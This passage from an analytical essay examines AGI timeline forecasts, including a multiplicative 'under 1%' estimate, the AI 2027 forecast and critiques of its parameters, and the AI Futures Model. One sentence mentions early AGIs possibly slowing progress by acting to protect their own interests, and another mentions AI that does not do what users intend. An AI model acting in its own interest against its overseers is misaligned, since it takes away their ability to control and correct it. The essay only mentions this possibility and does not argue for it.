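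Such a reader cannot simply copy the 0.38, however. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years, when even a short delay could push it past 2043. They advised anyone who expected it within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially. If the risks were spread evenly over 20 years, the 0.38 would become 0.61 over ten years and 0.82 over four. Those conversions are rough, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected regulation and war to become more likely as AGI came closer.

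### Where the derailment figures come from

Economic depression is the only factor whose estimate starts from a simple count of past events. The paper counts the Great Depression as the one American depression that slowed technology, citing a fall of more than 40% in US patent applications, which did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. One such event in about 200 years gives a 10% chance in 20 years. The paper assumes that half of all depressions would delay AGI past the deadline, which leaves a 95% chance of avoiding derailment.

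One depression in 200 years is little evidence for a base rate. Laplace's rule turns that count into a chance of about 1% a year and 18% over 20 years, which lowers the factor to 91%. The assumption that half of depressions would cause a delay isn't based on any count. One commenter in the online discussion of the paper found no slowdown after past financial crises in the size of AI models, the size of their datasets or the strength of chess programs, and thought one crisis in ten was a better guess than one in two. With the paper's 10% chance of a depression, that guess would make the factor 99%. None of these changes moves the final answer by more than 0.02 percentage points.

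The 90% chance of avoiding delay from pandemics combines a 95% chance for natural pandemics with a 95% chance for engineered ones. For natural pandemics, the paper starts from a published estimate, based on the history of epidemics, that implies a 1% annual risk of something like the 1918 influenza, or 18% by 2043. It lowers this by judgment to a 5% chance of a decisive delay, because vaccines might come quickly, the delay might be short, or the pandemic might come too late to matter. For engineered pandemics, the paper interprets outside forecasts as implying 2–6%. It gives one argument for lowering that range to 1–3% and another for raising it to 4–12%, and settles on 5%.

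The paper puts the chance that war derails transformative AGI at 30%. This is the product of two judgments, a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Most of the risk comes from Taiwan, which had 92% of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing in 2019. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that they were not experts in war and relied on other people's forecasts, which implied a 36% to 71% chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan over 15 years and a 20% to 45% chance of a global war by 2043.

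Both ends of the Taiwan range are weaker than they look. The 36% extends a 2021 forecast by six superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), who gave a 14% chance of a conflict that killed at least 100 people within five years. A conflict of that size could fall well short of an invasion. The 71% comes from polls in which 6% to 11% of international relations experts predicted military conflict within a year. The share of experts who expect a war is different from the probability of one, but the estimate uses that share as an annual probability, a step described in the paper as an interpretation.

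The authors leaned towards about 30% for a war over Taiwan and 10% for a global war, partly because their own 35-year lifetimes had been fairly peaceful. They then raised the total to 40%, an adjustment they call substantial, because a country that saw a rival close to AGI would have a reason to attack. If the two risks were independent, 30% and 10% would already combine to 37%, so the size of the adjustment depends on how much the risks overlap, which the paper does not estimate. The 75% chance that war would derail progress rests on an argument about how long chip production would take to move elsewhere, not on a record of past wars. Even so, replacing the 40% with 36% or 71%, the two ends of the range, changes the final answer only to 0.42% or 0.27%.

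**Regulation and AI-caused delay.** The paper acknowledges that its estimates here are guesses. It gives a 70% chance that people would not stop such a profitable technology, and a 90% chance that early AGIs would not slow progress themselves, whether by warning people of the danger or by acting to protect their own interests. In support, it lists technologies that societies held back, including human cloning since the 1990s, nuclear power since the 1970s and the editing of human embryos since about 2017. The list shows that such restraint happens, but a base rate would also require a count of the technologies that governments could have stopped and did not, which the paper lacks. Of the two largest derailment risks, the 30% for war therefore rests on a blend of other people's forecasts and the 30% for regulation on a guess, while the smallest risk is based on a historical count. By the five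 questions at the start of the report, the paper does better on disclosure than on base rates.

### Objections to the multiplication

Several commenters raised what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. Ten stages at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. The authors conceded that a product of ten probabilities will almost always be low. They also discussed a famous failed forecast from 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by treating it as six hurdles with a 50% chance each. But a candidate who had cleared five hurdles would probably have had a better than 50% chance at the sixth.

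One commenter thought the "fallacy" label was premature because Yudkowsky's case rested on two examples, and one of them, the commenter's own estimate of whether cryonics would work, had no known outcome yet. Businesses use the same method to predict how many visitors will become customers, and it works fairly well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered the charge by noting that the same chain gives 41% for 2100, so its structure does not force a low number. That is a fair reply to the claim that the method is rigged, but it leaves open whether the probabilities for 2043 are right.

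An appendix to the paper is less convincing. It lists 20 ways for transformative AGI to fail to arrive by 2043 and two ways for it to arrive, and suggests that a neutral starting guess might be 2 in 22, or 9%. It acknowledges that a list with the numbers reversed would suggest 91%. The exercise has the same weakness as the stages, since the result depends on how finely the author divides each outcome into separate ways it could happen.

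Commenters also objected that the conditions are not independent, since cheap AGI would attract the money to build chip factories. The probabilities can still be multiplied if the conditions are correlated, because each probability already assumes that the earlier conditions are met. Sanders replied that the 46% for chips and power was far above what the authors would have given without the earlier conditions. The dispute is about whether the authors fully accounted for those conditions when they chose the later probabilities.

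The authors probably did not fully account for the earlier steps when they estimated the risk from war. That factor assumes chip production has already grown enormously, and a commenter pointed out that Taiwan would then matter much less than it did in 2023. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that their estimate might depend too much on where chips were made at the time. The commenter also argued that strict regulation would slow algorithms and hardware, so a world that has met the technical conditions is less likely to have had strict rules. The authors had argued instead that visible progress would provoke regulation. Both effects seem real, and the paper gives no way to tell which is larger.

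The order of events also caused confusion, because if the technical conditions are met only just before 2043, little time remains for a war to derail anything. Sanders clarified that the derailments would come before those conditions are met. The first five numbers give the chance of success if nothing derails progress, and the last five give the chance that nothing does, in a world otherwise on course. The last five are therefore ordinary survival factors, of the kind a forecaster could apply to any other model's output.

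Another critic argued that most of the conditions describe factors that make AGI harder or easier, and that the effects of such factors should be added. If five independent quantities contribute to a total, the chance that the total is above average is one half, but the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32. Better algorithms can make up for scarce chips. Sanders answered that their probabilities were conditional, and the critic replied that conditioning does not help when a surplus in one factor can cover a shortfall in another. The paper allows for some of this trade-off, since its chip estimate averages over seven levels of need, but it makes no such allowance between, say, learning speed and robots.

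The same critic read the 70% for war as the ratio between a forecast that accounts for war and one that does not. On that reading, war is a consideration that lengthens timelines, and an even-handed forecaster would also list considerations that shorten them.

One reader noted that the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were hardly separate events, and preferred a single allowance for all delays. Sanders thought the worst wars, pandemics and slumps of the past century looked fairly independent, and said the paper's estimate for each risk assumed that the others did not occur. If the estimates did not assume this, then even if every derailment happened in the same worlds, the combined factor could be at most 0.7, the smallest individual factor, and the answer at most 0.74%.

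### Events that put progress back on track

The most damaging objection concerns what the chain leaves out. It has five ways to fall off course and no way to get back on. A commenter proposed a more symmetric calculation:

P(arrival) = P(on track) × P(no derailment) + P(off track) × P(something puts it back on track)

The commenter's examples were an international race like the space race, an AGI too expensive for wide use but good enough at science to supply the missing breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases AI funding. If each has a 5% chance, the estimate is about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 3%, and the estimate is 0.011 × 0.38 + 0.989 × 0.03, or about 3.4%, which is about eight times the paper's figure.

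The formula has the same form as Ord and colleagues' correction for an unsound model, and the jump has the same cause. The first term cannot exceed 1.1%, so almost any probability in the second term outweighs it. The title's "less than 1%" holds only if the combined chance of every possible rescue is below about 0.6%.

There are two reasons to discount the commenter's figure. The commenter gave the first, which is that if the technical estimates are right, worlds that are on track are barely on track, while worlds that are off track often miss by decades, so a setback changes the outcome more easily than a windfall does. The second is double counting. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their chip and power estimates already include some chance that AI transforms manufacturing, with wafer production growing by 85% a year in the extreme case, so the 1.1% already includes part of the boost the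 commenter adds. Sanders did not press either point. He replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had not given probability to such scenarios, that including them produces much higher numbers, and that it was very reasonable to include them.

A war could make transformative AGI by 2043 either less or more likely. One commenter put the chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make it more likely at perhaps 20%, and higher if the war began by 2030. The paper has a separate factor for the negative effect of war, but any positive effect could only be included in its technical estimates, if it is counted at all.

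The critic who worked out the rescue calculation still thought the derailments were a side issue. In the critic's view, the difference between 3%, 30% and 60% mattered more, and it depended on the first five conditions. Another commenter objected to the milestone itself, because the contest was concerned with the threat from advanced AI, and an expensive AGI without robot bodies might pose that threat. Dropping the cost and robot conditions gives about 4%, and dropping the chip condition as well gives about 9%, with every survival factor still included.

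### Later evidence

The rates that Crox took from Epoch AI's data in 2025 bear mainly on the first and third conditions. At 3.0x a year, algorithmic progress would cut the compute needed to train a given ability about 27-fold in three years. Savings in training do not carry over directly to running costs, and the 2023 estimate's range already spanned eight factors of ten, so it presumably included some of this progress. According to Sanders, lowering the estimate of the compute an AGI needs by one or two factors of ten would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the running-cost condition. That would raise the condition's probability from 16% to between 26% and 36%, and the final answer to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

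The chip condition has probably become more likely as well. The authors doubted that investors would pay for enough factories and power plants while the returns were uncertain. Anthropic's tenfold annual revenue growth makes the returns less speculative, though factories still take years to build.

In the 2023 discussion, Sanders named his own tests for the algorithms, all about self-driving vehicles. He would lower his forecast if driverless taxis still struggled with crowded car parks in 2030, or if most cars and trucks still needed drivers in 2043. He would leave it unchanged if self-driving vehicles were widely used in the United States by 2030 but little used elsewhere, and raise it a good deal if they could by then quickly learn to drive in new countries. Asked about 2053 instead of 2043, he guessed 3% without much thought.

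The war factor has hardly changed. The superforecasters' five-year window closed in July 2026 without a conflict on the scale they had described, which they had forecast as the more likely outcome. If a 40% risk is spread evenly over 20 years, there is a 93% chance of no severe war in the first three. Removing those years leaves a 35% risk over the remaining 17, which raises the war factor from 70% to about 74% and the final answer from 0.40% to 0.42%. Nobody can update the regulation factor this way, because it is a guess of 70% with no annual rate.

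## The AI 2027 forecast of 2025 and the charge of tuning

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders laid out their judgments as ten numbers that readers could change one at a time. In the best-known timeline forecast of 2025, the forecasters put most of their judgment into the inputs of a simulation, and critics charged that they had tuned those inputs to dates they already believed. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the AI Futures Project described, month by month, how AI could become superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks.

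In the scenario, a leading company develops a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic define this to mean that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer.

### Two methods and three sets of forecasters

One method extends the trend in AI time horizons. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had found that these doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, and every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes, the longest tasks on which the leading public model of early 2025 succeeded 80% of the time, and set the doubling time at 4.5 months. They chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need and calculated when the trend would reach it. They then added about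 four months for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracted about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. The simulation also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research, which brings the forecast date forward.

Lifland gave more weight to the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with a predicted date for AI to match the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds the months needed to close seven gaps between that benchmark and the real job, such as handling large codebases and working without tests that check the code.

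Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied their own figures. Everyone also gave an all-things-considered forecast. The table shows the medians published in April 2025, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending time horizons | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
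| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

FutureSearch reached a later date because its estimates for the six gaps other than time horizon were longer in total, not because it doubted the trend. Its estimate for the time-horizon gap was 12.7 months of progress at the 2024 pace, less than Lifland's 18 or Jurkovic's 16. Its medians for the other six add up to about 62 months, against 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. (Medians do not strictly add, so these totals are only a guide.) FutureSearch allowed 18 months for working without outside feedback, against Lifland's 6 and Jurkovic's 3, and 15 months for gaps that nobody had thought of, against 5.5 and 3. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that they had estimated most of these gaps much less rigorously than the time-horizon gap, for which they had better data.

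Some of the estimates were very rough. For the feedback gap, Lifland had the language model o3-mini multiply three guessed ranges and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right. For large codebases, he calculated six months and then halved it.

A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* argued that this kind of method has a poor history, because people discover new gaps once they have closed the listed ones. A respondent agreed that the precedent deserved attention, since people once thought solving chess would require AGI, but argued that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from superhuman coding. If the critic is right, the allowance for unknown gaps is one of the most important numbers in the method, and the forecasters' values for it differed by a factor of five.

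### The adjustment outside the models

Each of the three all-things-considered medians was later than the models' medians. Lifland's preferred model gave December 2028, and he published 2030, which is 13 to 24 months later. Lifland and Jurkovic explained only that these forecasts accounted for both models and other factors such as geopolitics and macroeconomics.

FutureSearch gave more specific reasons for its extra year. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*, it listed government intervention or a geopolitical crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, trouble at the leading companies (such as OpenAI losing a lawsuit over its restructuring), and the chance that companies would not give superhuman coders full priority. It also gave a general reason for adjusting, that forecasters find it hard to consider every factor when working inside a model.

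These reasons conflict with the forecast's stated condition of no major disruption, which an invasion of Taiwan would probably break, so it is unclear whether the all-things-considered medians already account for disruptions. A reader who multiplied them by a survival factor for war might count the risk of war twice.

### The date that replaced the fitted curve

The date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench looks like the most empirical input in the second method. The best AI of early 2025 scored about 0.6 on the benchmark, close to the 0.66 that a typical expert reached in eight hours, and Lifland and Jurkovic put the best humans at about 1.5. They fitted a logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, to the record scores so far, and it reached 1.5 in 2026.

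The simulation used the forecasters' own ranges instead of that curve. Lifland and FutureSearch entered September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic entered August 2025 to November 2026. Their stated reason for departing from the fit was that the first quarter of 2025 had brought no new record, so the curve probably rose slightly too fast. This supports a somewhat later date, but it does not explain a range of more than five years, or why Jurkovic's distribution peaked in mid to late 2025, before the curve's date.

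The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, made this substitution a main point of a long critique in mid-2025. He also doubted the curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that scores would level off around 2.0 and had tested ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, all well above the best human score. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never match the best humans.

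Lifland replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense when reference solutions to the tasks score 1.0, and that a guessed ceiling was better than no fit. He is right about the ceiling, but the exchange also supports titotal's point that the data could not determine the date. Lifland strongly favoured letting forecasters adjust a fitted estimate by intuition, and agreed that the write-up should have made clear that they had. Titotal at first called the omission a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the ranges in a table, but still thought the presentation misleading.

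### The 45% weight and the starting horizon

A larger judgment concerned the shape of the time-horizon trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that it would keep shrinking and a 10% chance that it would lengthen. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. In the shrinking case, which the forecast calls superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the time for n doublings is

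time = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As the number of doublings n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total time they take approaches 10T, where T is the length of the first doubling. With T at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. When titotal entered the year 2030, the formula returned a complex number.

Peter Johnson, a commenter whose suggestions Lifland later credited for a revision of the model, claimed that the starting horizon therefore hardly matters. He plotted simulations with starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours and reported that the dates barely moved. The table uses the formula to check this claim, with the median doubling time of 4.5 months and Lifland's requirement of ten working years (20,000 hours), before any speed-up from AI research.

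| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months, constant doubling time | Months, shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |
| 15 milliseconds | 32.2 | 145 | 43 |
| 15 minutes (the measured value) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 4 hours | 12.3 | 55 | 33 |

Johnson's claim holds when the doubling time shrinks. Changing the starting horizon from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours, almost a millionfold difference, then moves the date by 11 months. Lifland's median speed-ups roughly halve the calendar time, which leaves a difference of about six months. But Johnson plotted only these runs. With a constant doubling time, the same change moves the date by about seven and a half years, or nearly four after speed-ups. In the full simulation, lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds moved the median to 2035.

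Lifland first cited that movement as evidence that the model responded properly. He then conceded that its behaviour at very short horizons was probably wrong, since it still gave about a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year even if the best AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks. He explained that he had chosen the 45% for AIs with a 15-minute horizon and would have chosen a much lower figure for weaker ones. This defence is fair, because Johnson had changed one input without adjusting another that should change with it.

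The same formula explains why Lifland and Jurkovic got the same median year despite requiring very different time horizons. Raising the required horizon from Jurkovic's month and a half to Lifland's ten years adds 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but fewer than 8 if it shrinks. The formula also weakens the claim in the forecast's summary that every model made 2027 one of the most likely years, because the most likely year depends heavily on the cluster of runs in which the doubling time shrinks. Even with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the distribution peaked in mid-2026. Lifland attributed the peak partly to the slowdown in compute and research staff that he expected from about 2029.

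The result also depends on the 10% rate, which the original simulation treated as fixed. With a 15-minute start, a rate of 5% gives 51 months and a rate of 15% gives 28. When Lifland later added uncertainty around the rate, the median moved by only one month, because spreading values around 10% barely changes the middle of the distribution. Choosing a different centre, which no data determine, moves the median by a year or more.

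### Reasons for the accelerating trend

One reason Lifland and Jurkovic gave for thinking that doubling times would shrink was that METR's trend had sped up in 2024. Titotal answered that a recent speed-up does not favour this particular curve over others, and METR had warned that the change could be a one-time boost. Johnson accused them of double counting. He argued that the simulation already assumed AI was speeding up AI research, which would explain a faster trend, so the same few data points could not also justify a second source of acceleration. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also leaned against reading the speed-up as superexponential, partly because other benchmarks had sped up at the same time.

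The forecast's conceptual argument was that the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, because a person who can plan a long project needs few new skills for a longer one. Titotal doubted that this applies to language models, because they learn from examples and far more examples exist of short tasks than of long ones. He also calculated that near the end of the curve, at median inputs, AI goes from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, not counting any speed-up from AI research. A person might make such a step by learning on the job, but a model would need new training, which takes longer than five weeks.

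Lifland granted that his choice of function was fairly arbitrary, but he still found titotal's alternative less plausible. He thought the argument based on people was strongest at very long horizons, where going from 100 to 1,000 years seems easier than going from one day to ten. He dropped another argument, made in a footnote, that the true trend was steeper than the public one because the delay between training a model and releasing it was getting shorter. Titotal showed that shorter delays instead make public progress look faster than it is.

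### Checks against earlier data

Titotal wanted to see the model reproduce past data before anyone relied on its forecasts. He fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves without endorsing any of them. Each had a plausible story about which data to trust, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

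He also ran the assumed speed-up of AI research backwards. It implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. This happened because the code interpolated the whole speed-up factor, which fell below 1 at earlier dates, as if AI had once slowed its own development. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported that they had meant to interpolate only the part of the factor above 1, which would have kept the whole factor from falling below 1. This bug caused the nine-month error. In their example, the code used a factor of 3.06 halfway to the milestone instead of the intended 1.87.

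Titotal found that a graph the scenario's writers had shared widely as the forecast's time-horizon curve did not come from the simulation. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. An early version also left out the two oldest models, which fitted the curve badly. Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent the model, apologised, and produced a graph of actual simulation runs.

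### The charge that the parameters followed intuition

Another commenter was harsher, concluding that the forecasters had either ignored each technical detail or adjusted it to support their intuitions. The commenter still took those intuitions seriously, because the forecasters were capable people with good records. But a well-informed hunch differs as evidence from a simple extrapolation, and readers could easily mistake one for the other. Johnson argued that a forecaster with no prior commitment to a date near 2027 would have run a sensitivity analysis and told readers prominently that two accelerating terms largely determined the result.

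A participant in the same discussion replied that the scenario had never been based on the forecast, which was a sanity check showing that the scenario did not contradict reasonable assumptions. Titotal's six curves weaken that check, because if a forecaster can find a plausible trend for almost any date, finding one for 2027 proves little. Kokotajlo thought the participant's description somewhat accurate but too dismissive. The team had first set AGI in 2027 because that was his median, based on general arguments and a crude early version of the gaps method. It then developed the scenario and the models side by side. The later modelling and some new evidence moved his median to 2028, but the team kept the scenario's date because a rewrite would have taken a long time and changed few of its implications. He said they would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

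Lifland defended the model by arguing that no forecaster can include every important factor without estimating some by intuition, and that publishing the estimates lets others criticise them. He also called it the "least bad" model available. The commenter who had made the harsher charge answered that being better than the alternatives does not make a forecast good, and preferred METR's plain trend because it depends less on the forecaster's intuition. However, forecasting from that trend also requires a judgment about what horizon is needed. By titotal's reading, the trend reaches the horizon Jurkovic requires in 2031 and the one Lifland requires in 2035.

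Lifland also pointed to the three forecasts printed together, which showed how much the date depends on the inputs. The benchmarks and gaps model gave 2027 with Jurkovic's inputs and 2032 with FutureSearch's. Publishing the forecasts together was good disclosure, but they understate the uncertainty because all three used the same structure. Another critic argued that someone who cannot choose between 40 and 50 for an input should run the model with both and report a range of medians. Lifland agreed that nobody could pin down the inputs precisely, but still thought the framework useful.

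Lifland's last argument was that the modelling had changed minds. His own dates became earlier and then somewhat later, and Kokotajlo's moved back a year. A model that only reproduced its makers' beliefs would not have changed them. The April figures also count against the simplest version of the charge. Lifland's preferred model gave December 2028 while he believed 2030, and he would presumably have made the two agree if he had been tuning the model to his own view. These figures do not rule out a milder bias towards keeping 2027 plausible. Lifland said that he had tried not to fit the inputs to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

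### Concessions and corrections

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for the errors he found. They accepted that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model, since it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon report. They also agreed to explain that even the "exponential" case accelerates once AI speeds up research. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. They first replied that the critique would not move their overall median significantly, but Lifland later said that it plausibly would.

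By then Lifland had revised the model, mostly in response to Johnson. The revision moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in research, which added 13 months to the first median and 8 to the second. Lifland also replaced the fixed 45% with a schedule in which a quarter of runs accelerated from the start and most others began to accelerate later, at a randomly chosen horizon. Titotal objected that about 90% of runs now accelerated eventually, and that evidence of a recent speed-up could not support an acceleration that had yet to begin. The revised models still gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

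Two more corrections followed in December 2025. Lifland found a mistake in his estimate that making a superhuman coder fast and cheap would take 6.9 months. The corrected reasoning gave either 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data. The forecast also gained a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Lifland had hesitated to add one because he feared some readers would dismiss the work, and he had wondered at the time whether that hesitation was motivated reasoning.

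### Was 2030 the better forecast?

In December 2025, when the AI Futures Project published its successor model, Lifland wrote that he was glad he had pushed his forecast later and that 2030 now "looks more right" than December 2028. He attributed the adjustment to unknown unknowns, meaning mistakes and omissions that nobody had yet found. In April the stated reason had been geopolitics and macroeconomics, given only as examples. The difference matters because finding errors in the code can justify an adjustment made for undiscovered errors, but not one made for geopolitical events such as a war.

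Part of his claim is already supported, though the milestone has not been reached. The model did contain undiscovered mistakes, and correcting them mostly made the dates later. In the first revision of the benchmarks-and-gaps model, five of the seven changes lengthened the forecast and two shortened it. Together they moved it 15 months later, which is within the range of his original adjustment. An allowance for error was therefore sensible, although critics of an early date are more likely to look for the errors that made it early.

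The claim that 2030 is closer to the truth is weaker, because Lifland compared it with a new model of his own. With his median inputs, that model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2031. Almost any lengthening would have looked like an improvement against this date, because every median between December 2028 and December 2034 would have been closer to it than December 2028. The new model is also not an independent test. With the same inputs, its date was about five years later than that of the old time-horizon method's version with shrinking doublings, and the project attributed most of the gap to changes in how it modelled research. Only about 0.6 years came from measured time horizons growing more slowly than the old inputs had predicted.

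Lifland's own dates then moved the other way. AI Productivity (2026), a technology website, reported that early in 2026 he had moved his median for the automated coder earlier, from early 2032 to mid-2030. The automated coder is an easier milestone, which his December model predicted about a year before the superhuman coder. If that gap still held, his implied date for the superhuman coder was about mid-2031, still closer to 2030 than to December 2028. But another revision of the same size would move it to about autumn 2029, roughly midway between the two forecasts.

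Later figures do not settle the matter either. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, but this estimate applies to the scenario, not to Lifland's two medians. Its new forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, whereas his 2030 forecast was supposed to allow for geopolitics. Comparing the medians requires knowing when a superhuman coder arrives. That date may be hard to establish, because the forecast concerns a system inside a leading company, which might not announce it.

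## Adjustments published with the AI Futures Model, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the models behind its 2027 scenario with a single new one, the AI Futures Model. Project members published their own forecasts alongside the model's output and explained the differences. They did so again during 2026, so readers can compare three people's adjustments to the same model and see how those adjustments looked when new evidence arrived.

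### How the model dates an automated coder

The model starts from METR's trend in time horizons. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an automated coder would need, and the model uses the trend to calculate how much effective compute that would take. It then projects the growth of the leading company's effective compute from its supply of chips and researchers and from AI systems' contribution to its research. Simply extending METR's trend would ignore that contribution and possible slowdowns in chip production, investment and hiring.

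The calculation continues after the automated coder arrives. Once AI does all the coding, progress depends more on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher in taste, which makes the human research staff unnecessary. The project defines superintelligence, a later milestone, as an AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional. Here, "takeoff" means the period between the automated coder and superintelligence.

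In August 2026 the project added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses the growth of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company, and the other uses the leading company's revenue. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines them.

### Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes

With Lifland's inputs, the December model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, and put his 10th percentile at mid-2027. He was allowing for undiscovered mistakes and correcting for the model's assumption that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would make the dates a bit later, at least if companies cannot rely fully on AI-generated training data.

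He wrote that he was lengthening his forecast by less than in 2025 because his team had tested the new model much more thoroughly. He added 13 to 24 months in 2025 and about 18 in December, so the difference is hard to see in months. It is clearer as a proportion, since he lengthened a wait of 44 months by 30% to 55% in 2025 and a wait of about five years by roughly 30% in December.

Lifland stretched the late tail more than the middle. He moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, whereas adding 30% to every waiting time would have moved it to about 2073. This is consistent with allowing for undiscovered mistakes, because doubt about a model affects the late percentiles most. He also linked to a supplement listing all the adjustments he had considered. The list is useful because a forecaster who reports only the adjustments he made could have chosen them selectively.

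In August 2026 he gave the same two reasons in almost the same words, including the remark that he was adjusting "by less than last time". "Last time" still referred to the 2025 model, so readers cannot tell from the remark whether he had reduced the adjustment since December. The size of the new adjustment appears only in a linked chart. His adjusted median was January 2030, about two and a half years earlier than in December, and his 90th percentile was October 2070.

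Work on the model between the two posts gave Lifland some support. The project found that an approximation in its code, which ignored the help AI already gives to research, would have made the automated coder arrive too early. The project had also left out the time a company needs to retrain its models with new algorithms, and including that time made takeoff slower. Lifland had allowed for mistakes of this kind, and correcting them moved the results in the direction he had expected.

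### Kokotajlo's wider and then narrower forecast

In December, Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029, though he had reasons to move it in either direction. His intuition was that an automated coder was less than five years away, given how much coding agents had improved in the past year. He thought the model was more likely to be right than his intuition, but gave the intuition some weight because it had served him well over the previous decade. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates. However, he felt he should err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates.

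He also worried about depending so much on METR's trend. Replacing his accelerating time-horizon curve with a plain exponential moved the automated coder five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, the plain exponential gave 2030.

Kokotajlo responded by widening the distribution in both directions. He gave about a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and about a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. This makes sense when a forecaster distrusts an input but doesn't know whether it is too high or too low.

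He planned to revisit the forecast within a few months and expected to move it somewhat earlier, which is odd because a forecaster who expects to raise the probability of an early date should raise it immediately. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities he expects to hold later. This rule does not strictly apply to medians, however, and he may already have allowed for part of the expected change. By April 2026, his median had moved to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

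He had also announced some adjustments in advance. If AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, he would take it as evidence for shorter timelines, and if it doubled or less, as evidence for longer ones. Rules like these make it harder for a forecaster to reinterpret evidence after seeing it, but he did not say how much each result would change his forecast.

By August he had switched from widening the distribution to narrowing it. He was struck that the three methods for setting the requirement gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He described the methods as independent, but he had chosen the parameters for all three, and they use the same projection of effective compute, so an error in that projection would move all three dates together.

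He also moved the median one month earlier to reflect a separate estimate based on the pace of events. Progress had run at about 75% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario, which had placed the automated coder at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% speed, those 21 months become 28, which moves the date to mid-2027. His adjusted median was November 2027, so the model's own must have been about December. The model's median and the pace estimate were therefore about five months apart, and a one-month shift gives the pace estimate roughly a fifth of the weight.

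### Halstead's ten percentage points

In August, Halstead cut the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Some of the factors he listed were reasons to raise these probabilities. The model did not track research taste directly, and early results from a new evaluation suggested that one recent AI system already matched human experts on the tasks it covered. The model's investment projections dated from December, and he had since become more optimistic about spending. He weighed these factors against unknown unknowns and the possibility that unreliable AI judgment, or AI that does not do what its users intend, would hold back automation.

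The two cuts together do not determine how much he trusts the model. If doubt about the model explains both cuts, his forecast for the case in which the model is wrong must rise by exactly 20 percentage points between 2030 and 2035, as the model's forecast does, but the level of his forecast for that case is still unknown.

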